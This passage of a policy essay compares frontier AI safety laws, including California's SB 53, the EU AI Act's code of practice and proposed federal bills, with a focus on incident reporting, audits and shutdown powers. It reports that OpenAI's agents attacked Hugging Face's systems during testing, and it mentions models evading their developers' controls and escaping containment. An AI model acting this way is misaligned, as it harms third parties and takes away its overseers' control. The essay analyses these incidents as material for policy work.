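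New York's law is similar but shortens the reporting deadline to 72 hours and allows fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. CSIS notes that it lacks the whistleblower protections found in most comparable laws. An early version required outside evaluation of models, but legislators removed the requirement after fierce opposition. California's legislature added a similar one to SB 53 in July 2025 and later removed it. Both laws now require developers only to disclose whether they used an outside evaluator.

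Illinois kept the audit requirement. According to Tam's *Emerging Frontier AI Safety Requirements*, developers there will need an independent compliance audit every year from 2028. Until then, none of the three laws will require developers to let an outsider check their work.

### Disclosing a plan and having a good one

The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee noted in its analysis of SB 53 that the bill sets no particular standards and only requires developers to say "whether and how" they assess and manage catastrophic risks. A developer could in principle comply by publishing a weak plan.

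Singer and Phillips-Robins (2025) point out in *California Just Passed the First U.S. Frontier AI Law* that the law binds a developer to the framework it publishes. Suppose one developer promises to test every model for its ability to help with biological weapons, while another promises to "consider appropriate tests". If both skip the test, the first has broken its framework and the second probably hasn't. Developers therefore have a reason to write vague frameworks, just as the threat of a deception case gives them a reason to write vague pledges.

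A developer may also change its framework, but large developers must report major changes within 30 days, according to Mondaq's *How GCs Can Get Ahead Of California's Transparency In Frontier Artificial Intelligence*. The rule allows a company to weaken a commitment openly, as Anthropic did in February when it narrowed its promise to pause. Weakening one quietly is riskier because SB 53 prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or about how far a company follows its own framework (Davis Wright Tremaine, *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law*, 2025). If OpenAI had written its disputed 20 percent pledge into such a framework, the Attorney General could have asked what the 20 percent referred to.

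Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* takes a more generous view of the law, saying it creates a duty of care that regulators and courts can evaluate. This may be right. A judge in a negligence case could ask why one developer's framework leaves out a test that all its rivals run. But that would happen after someone had been hurt, and the judge would have to decide how much care was enough because the statute doesn't specify it.

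The fines also suit disclosure better than safety. Publishing a document costs a developer very little, so a $1 million fine is probably enough to make it publish. The same fine would not persuade a developer to carry out the hypothetical safety measure that cost it $19 million in money and lost time, even if the state caught every breach. For a company with $50 billion in annual revenue, $1 million is 0.002 percent of a year's sales, though fines for repeated violations could add up to more and a public lawsuit would hurt the company's reputation.

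### SB 53's first year

In February 2026, Mondaq reported that the state's Office of Emergency Services had not yet released its official system for reporting incidents, though its website listed a contact for reports in the meantime.

The first serious test came in July, when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. Pho (2026) reports in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* that California officials said the attack did not meet SB 53's threshold for a report. The law counts a loss of control as a critical incident if it results in death or injury, and nobody was hurt. It also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around safety controls, which seems closer to what happened, but only if the deception shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

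GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* observes that the public learned of the recent incidents only through independent research and disclosures by developers, breached companies and government evaluators. Mandatory reporting apparently added nothing to what the public knew, which is a bad failure for a reporting law.

A lower threshold would have helped only slightly in this case, because Hugging Face had already gone public on July 16, four days before OpenAI concluded that its agents were responsible. If the 15 days had started when OpenAI reached that conclusion, the report would have been due on August 4. It would have been due on July 23 under New York's 72-hour limit and on July 22 under a 48-hour limit. Mondaq also points out that SB 53's reporting period starts when a developer "discovers" an incident, but the law doesn't define "discover". A developer that monitors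 its agents badly gets more time to report, so a reporting deadline is of limited use without a duty to monitor.

The law is also hard to judge from outside. CalMatters (2025) reported that the public cannot obtain incident reports through records requests. The state shares them with the governor and legislators, possibly with parts removed. The Office of Emergency Services must start producing anonymised yearly summaries in 2027, which should at least show how many reports it receives. But a low number could mean that developers had few incidents, that they failed to notice them, or that the reporting threshold was too high.

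Checking whether developers follow their frameworks is harder still. ARI's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) objects that the law has no systematic way to verify compliance, so the state must depend on news stories, whistleblower tips and the Attorney General's suspicions. Late amendments weakened whistleblowers as a source by narrowing the group of employees the law protects, according to Winshell's *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (2025).

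Two detailed assessments appeared in the autumn. The more sympathetic, the Carnegie Endowment's November report *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi 2026), treats SB 53 mainly as a way to produce evidence for later policy. The law leaves companies to design their own safeguards and disclose the evidence behind them, while government bodies check the claims. According to the report, California must still build its capacity to evaluate models and ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents.

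Several people who wrote the Carnegie report had also worked on Bommasani, Singer and colleagues' *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which first set out this approach. One contributor has since joined the state office that receives the incident reports, another has joined Anthropic, and an adviser has joined OpenAI. They know the subject well, but they are not the most independent judges of whether the approach works.

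*Regulating the Frontier* (2026), John Bailey's report for the American Enterprise Institute, calls mandated transparency "the right starting point" for a technology that changes too quickly for detailed rules. This endorsement of a mandate is notable from a think tank that usually favours free markets, though it concerns the design of the laws more than their results.

Neither view establishes that SB 53 has made any model safer. CSIS found that the state bills that became law were modest and mirrored existing industry practice. If the leading developers would have published their frameworks anyway, the law didn't cause them to do so, just as a tax credit doesn't cause work that is already under way, though California doesn't pay developers to comply. The law may also stop a developer from abandoning the practice later, but this benefit would take years to appear.

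Enforcement has started to look more serious. In mid-November, Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI to hold it legally responsible for cyberattacks by its agents, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. Because the suit is about the attacks, it may show more about the extent of developers' liability for harm than about the value of compulsory disclosure.

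### Auditors that nobody has to hire

In September 2026 California also passed two laws on outside checks of AI. SB 813 sets up a framework for independent organisations that assess AI systems, and AB 1405 creates a state registry of AI auditors and sets standards for their independence and integrity. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who wrote AB 1405, said the state could not expect the industry to "grade its own homework", according to CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*.

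California regulates the auditors, but Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) reports that the new laws do not require companies to use them. SB 813 is therefore closer to Arbel's proposed safety certificate than to Illinois's compulsory audit, though Arbel would also give customers a discount for buying certified products.

Voluntary certification is still useful preparation for compulsory audits, which would achieve little without competent auditors. California can now register auditors before it needs them, which may be soon. On November 18, Governor Gavin Newsom released recommendations from a panel of four experts. Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026) reports that the panel recommends that the state set baseline standards and require independent testing throughout a model's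 training, development and deployment.

CalMatters reports that the panel wants the state to license auditors and consider assigning them to developers. Rif Saurous of METR, the organisation that investigated the Hugging Face attack, told a state Senate hearing that auditors are under "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with the laboratories to get more work. Having the state assign auditors would remove much of that pressure.

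The panel would also cut the 15-day reporting deadline to 48 hours, extend whistleblower protection to contractors and former employees, and let officials order an emergency shutdown when a company refuses to contain a dangerous system. In June, CSIS described this "kill switch" as an idea that had lost support, since none of the newer state bills included it. The summer's incidents revived support for the idea. These are still proposals, because legislators cannot introduce bills until December 7.

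### Europe's optional code

The European Union provides a better test of an optional scheme backed by law. Since August 2, 2025, its AI Act has required providers of general-purpose models to document them, follow a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. Providers of the most powerful models must also test for and reduce "systemic" risks, protect the models against theft and report serious incidents. The EU presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold. CSIS notes that the EU can also designate smaller models. Providers of models that were on the market before August 2, 2025, have until August 2027 to comply.

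A voluntary code of practice describes how to meet these duties. About two dozen companies had signed it by August 2025, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and the French company Mistral. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta declined to sign, saying the code created legal uncertainty and included measures that went beyond the Act.

Meta still has to obey the Act, but it must find another way to show the European Commission that it complies, and it can expect more requests for information. xAI is in the same position on transparency and copyright. The Commission can also take a company's commitments under the code into account when it sets a fine, so signing offers some reward, but the safety duties apply whether or not a company signs.

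Suppose demonstrating compliance costs $5 million for a company that signs the EU's code and $20 million for one that doesn't. A company that refuses to sign pays an extra $15 million and must still do the safety work, whereas a company that refuses an American tax credit loses the credit and can skip the work. The EU can therefore tolerate a company's refusal, but the same refusal can defeat an incentives-only policy, especially if that company is the most dangerous one.

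The penalties are also much larger than California's. The Commission can fine a provider up to 3 percent of its worldwide yearly revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $50 billion in revenue, that is up to $1.5 billion, or 1,500 times the maximum for a single violation of SB 53.

These powers to fine began only on August 2, 2026, so it is too early to know how the Commission will use them. GovAI reports that OpenAI notified EU authorities about the Hugging Face attack, although California did not consider it reportable, so the European rules evidently cover a wider range of incidents. But GovAI also notes that they do not require an independent investigation of an incident, and CSIS adds that the Act doesn't mandate outside evaluations.

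The Act also did not prevent the accidents. OpenAI and Anthropic, which signed the code, and Meta, which refused, all disclosed breaches during safety tests this summer. Three companies are far too few to compare the safety of signatories with that of others, but these breaches show that a duty to manage risk, even one backed by a large fine, does not guarantee that a company manages it well.

### Objections to mandates

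Supporters of rewards argue that nobody knows enough about AI safety to write good rules. The Carnegie report calls this an evidence dilemma, because acting early may lock in rules that don't work, while waiting leaves the public exposed. The usual reply is that a government can start with duties that don't depend on a reliable safety test, such as requiring developers to isolate their agents, report escapes and keep a working way to shut a model down.

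This reply is mostly right, but California's reporting threshold shows that even a simple duty can miss its target. The state also made the law, SB 53, hard to correct. According to Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*, earlier drafts let the Attorney General update the key definitions, but the final version has the Department of Technology recommend changes to the legislature. Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow* prefers SB 53 to SB 1047, the tougher bill that Newsom vetoed in 2024, but warns that SB 53's value depends on execution and on keeping the definition of "frontier" up to date.

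Rules may also protect the largest companies from competition. If compliance costs $5 million a year, that is 1 percent of revenue for a developer that has just passed California's $500 million threshold, but 0.01 percent for one with $50 billion. The revenue threshold exempts start-ups from the heaviest duties, but it also exempts a small company with a very dangerous model, so legislators can't fully answer this objection without making the law worse at preventing catastrophes. A threshold based only on danger would be better, but it would bring back the problem of measuring danger.

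Foreign and freely available models pose a different problem. In *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, Matias and Zhang (2026) argue that frontier laws leave out many risky systems. They cite University of Toronto researchers who showed in June that publicly available models running on local machines could power a computer worm, a program that spreads by itself, and that this worm could adapt its strategy from one device to the next. Neither a law aimed at the few largest developers nor a tax credit for them would reach the person who released such a worm, so the example supports additional rules and defences more than rewards.

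Mandates can reach foreign companies that want to sell in the market, as American developers have found in Europe. American states can influence one another in a similar way. The GW Regulatory Studies Center suggests that California, New York and Illinois may set a national standard in practice, since developers are likely to follow the strictest common rules everywhere. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute objects to this influence. He told Congress in *Adam Thierer Testimony, Hearing on "AI at a Crossroads"* that Sacramento and Albany "should not be dictating AI policy for the entire nation". His complaint about democracy is fair, since a voter in Texas has no say in California's laws, but a federal law could address it as well as deregulation could.

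The objection best supported by the evidence so far is that paperwork may replace safety. SB 53 requires companies to publish, summarise and report, and a company can do all of this while its agents are breaking into another company's systems. Even Illinois's audits check for compliance, so a developer could pass by faithfully carrying out an inadequate plan. Still, the documents let people compare a developer's promises with its conduct, and the legal ban on misleading statements gives them more weight than a blog post. To go beyond paperwork, a state would need its own minimum standards and inspectors who can examine how a developer runs its tests.

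Mandates also give power to officials who may use it badly. An early example of this risk came on June 12, 2026, when, according to CSIS, the federal government issued an export control directive that blocked non-US citizens from using Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models. De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, describes a 19-day shutdown of Anthropic's frontier models under an export control order. This shows that a government with legal power over a domestic developer can stop it quickly, which no reward could do, but not that the shutdown made anyone safer.

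De Mooy's main complaint is that the government dealt with developers that summer without published criteria. She suggests copying older export rules, under which the government published technical limits for encryption and computer hardware but kept its assessment methods secret. Developers would then know when a review applied to them without seeing the tests in advance.

### The argument over which mandates

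By late 2026, much of the debate in Congress had moved from whether to bind frontier developers to how to do it. The FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) has 11 co-sponsors from both parties. According to Crowell & Moring, the bill would require independent audits, incident reports and continuing safety assessments. The Commerce Secretary could suspend or restrict a model that "presents an imminent catastrophic risk". This power would cover development and internal use as well as release, which matters because the summer's breaches happened during testing.

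Anthropic has given members of Congress a draft AI safety bill. According to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), it would require developers to test models, publish safety plans, protect whistleblowers and report major incidents. Outside evaluators registered with the Commerce Department would regularly review each developer and have 72 hours to report an imminent risk of the kinds listed in the bill. In the policy framework behind the draft, the rules apply to developers of very large models if their yearly AI revenue exceeds $500 million or their yearly AI research budget exceeds $1 billion. The budget threshold would cover a well-funded laboratory with few customers, which California's revenue threshold could miss.

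The proposals differ most over who can stop a model, and when:

| | FRONTIER Act | Anthropic's draft | California panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grounds for a halt | Imminent catastrophic risk | Foreseeable, near-term risk of over $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people | Dangerous system that its developer refuses to contain |
| Who decides | Commerce Secretary | Federal judge, at the Commerce Department's request | State officials |
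| Outside checks | Independent audits | Registered evaluators | State-licensed auditors |

Under Anthropic's draft, the danger must also come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that escapes its developer's control. Baker Botts notes that no incident disclosed so far has done $1 billion of damage or caused widespread deaths. The power might still have been useful in the summer, because the test concerns what a model might do next. However, a judge would need evidence of that risk, and the developer would hold most of it. It is also unclear whether a court would add together the damage from separate attacks. A model likely to enable ten attacks costing $200 million each would pass the threshold only if the court did so.

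Going to court protects a developer from an arbitrary order but takes time, and an escaped model could do a great deal of damage during a week of legal argument. A Secretary who can act alone is faster, but could more easily issue an order that is mistaken or politically motivated. Congress could reduce this conflict between speed and protection by allowing an immediate order that expires after a few days unless a judge confirms it.

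The other main dispute is over state law. Anthropic's draft would override some state rules on disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting, whereas Trahan's November rewrite of the FRONTIER Act is meant to let stricter state laws stand. Some supporters of regulation think preemption can outweigh a bill's safety provisions. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) wrote that the Great American AI Act, which circulated in mid-2026, was the best federal framework for frontier safety yet proposed, but that it would be harmful on balance because it would override so many state laws. Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53 and SB 1047 and will join the House in January, wants federal fines for developers that violate independently verified safety standards, which would create a duty to be safe as well as to disclose.

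### Why developers ask for rules

*OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in August OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, a law it had opposed. Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* dates the opposition to 2024, when the bill under discussion was SB 1047, not SB 53. OpenAI wanted the state to require developers to monitor models during training and testing for attempts to break through another organisation's security. It also wanted stronger protection against models that get around a developer's own controls.

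OpenAI's request can be read as real concern about risk. Its agents had just attacked another company, and it asked for a duty that would have covered that failure. The request addressed a weakness in SB 53 that the 15-day deadline could not fix. A company that only wanted to look responsible could have asked for something vaguer.

OpenAI's position can also be read as self-interest. It had to improve its monitoring after the attack anyway, so a law would mostly impose new costs on rivals that had not yet done so. Engadget reports that OpenAI also presented state law as a possible blueprint for a national standard, and an established company has reason to want one set of rules that it helped to write. Anthropic's draft raises the same suspicion. Among federal agencies, only the Commerce Department could suspend a model, and it would first have to persuade a judge. The draft came only months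 after an export control order had shut down Anthropic's own models.

The two motives can easily coexist, since a careful developer is at less of a disadvantage when the law also binds its rivals. Legislators can look at which duties a company leaves out of its proposals, and ask smaller developers and independent researchers what those duties would cost and what they would prevent. They don't need to work out which motive is stronger to do this.
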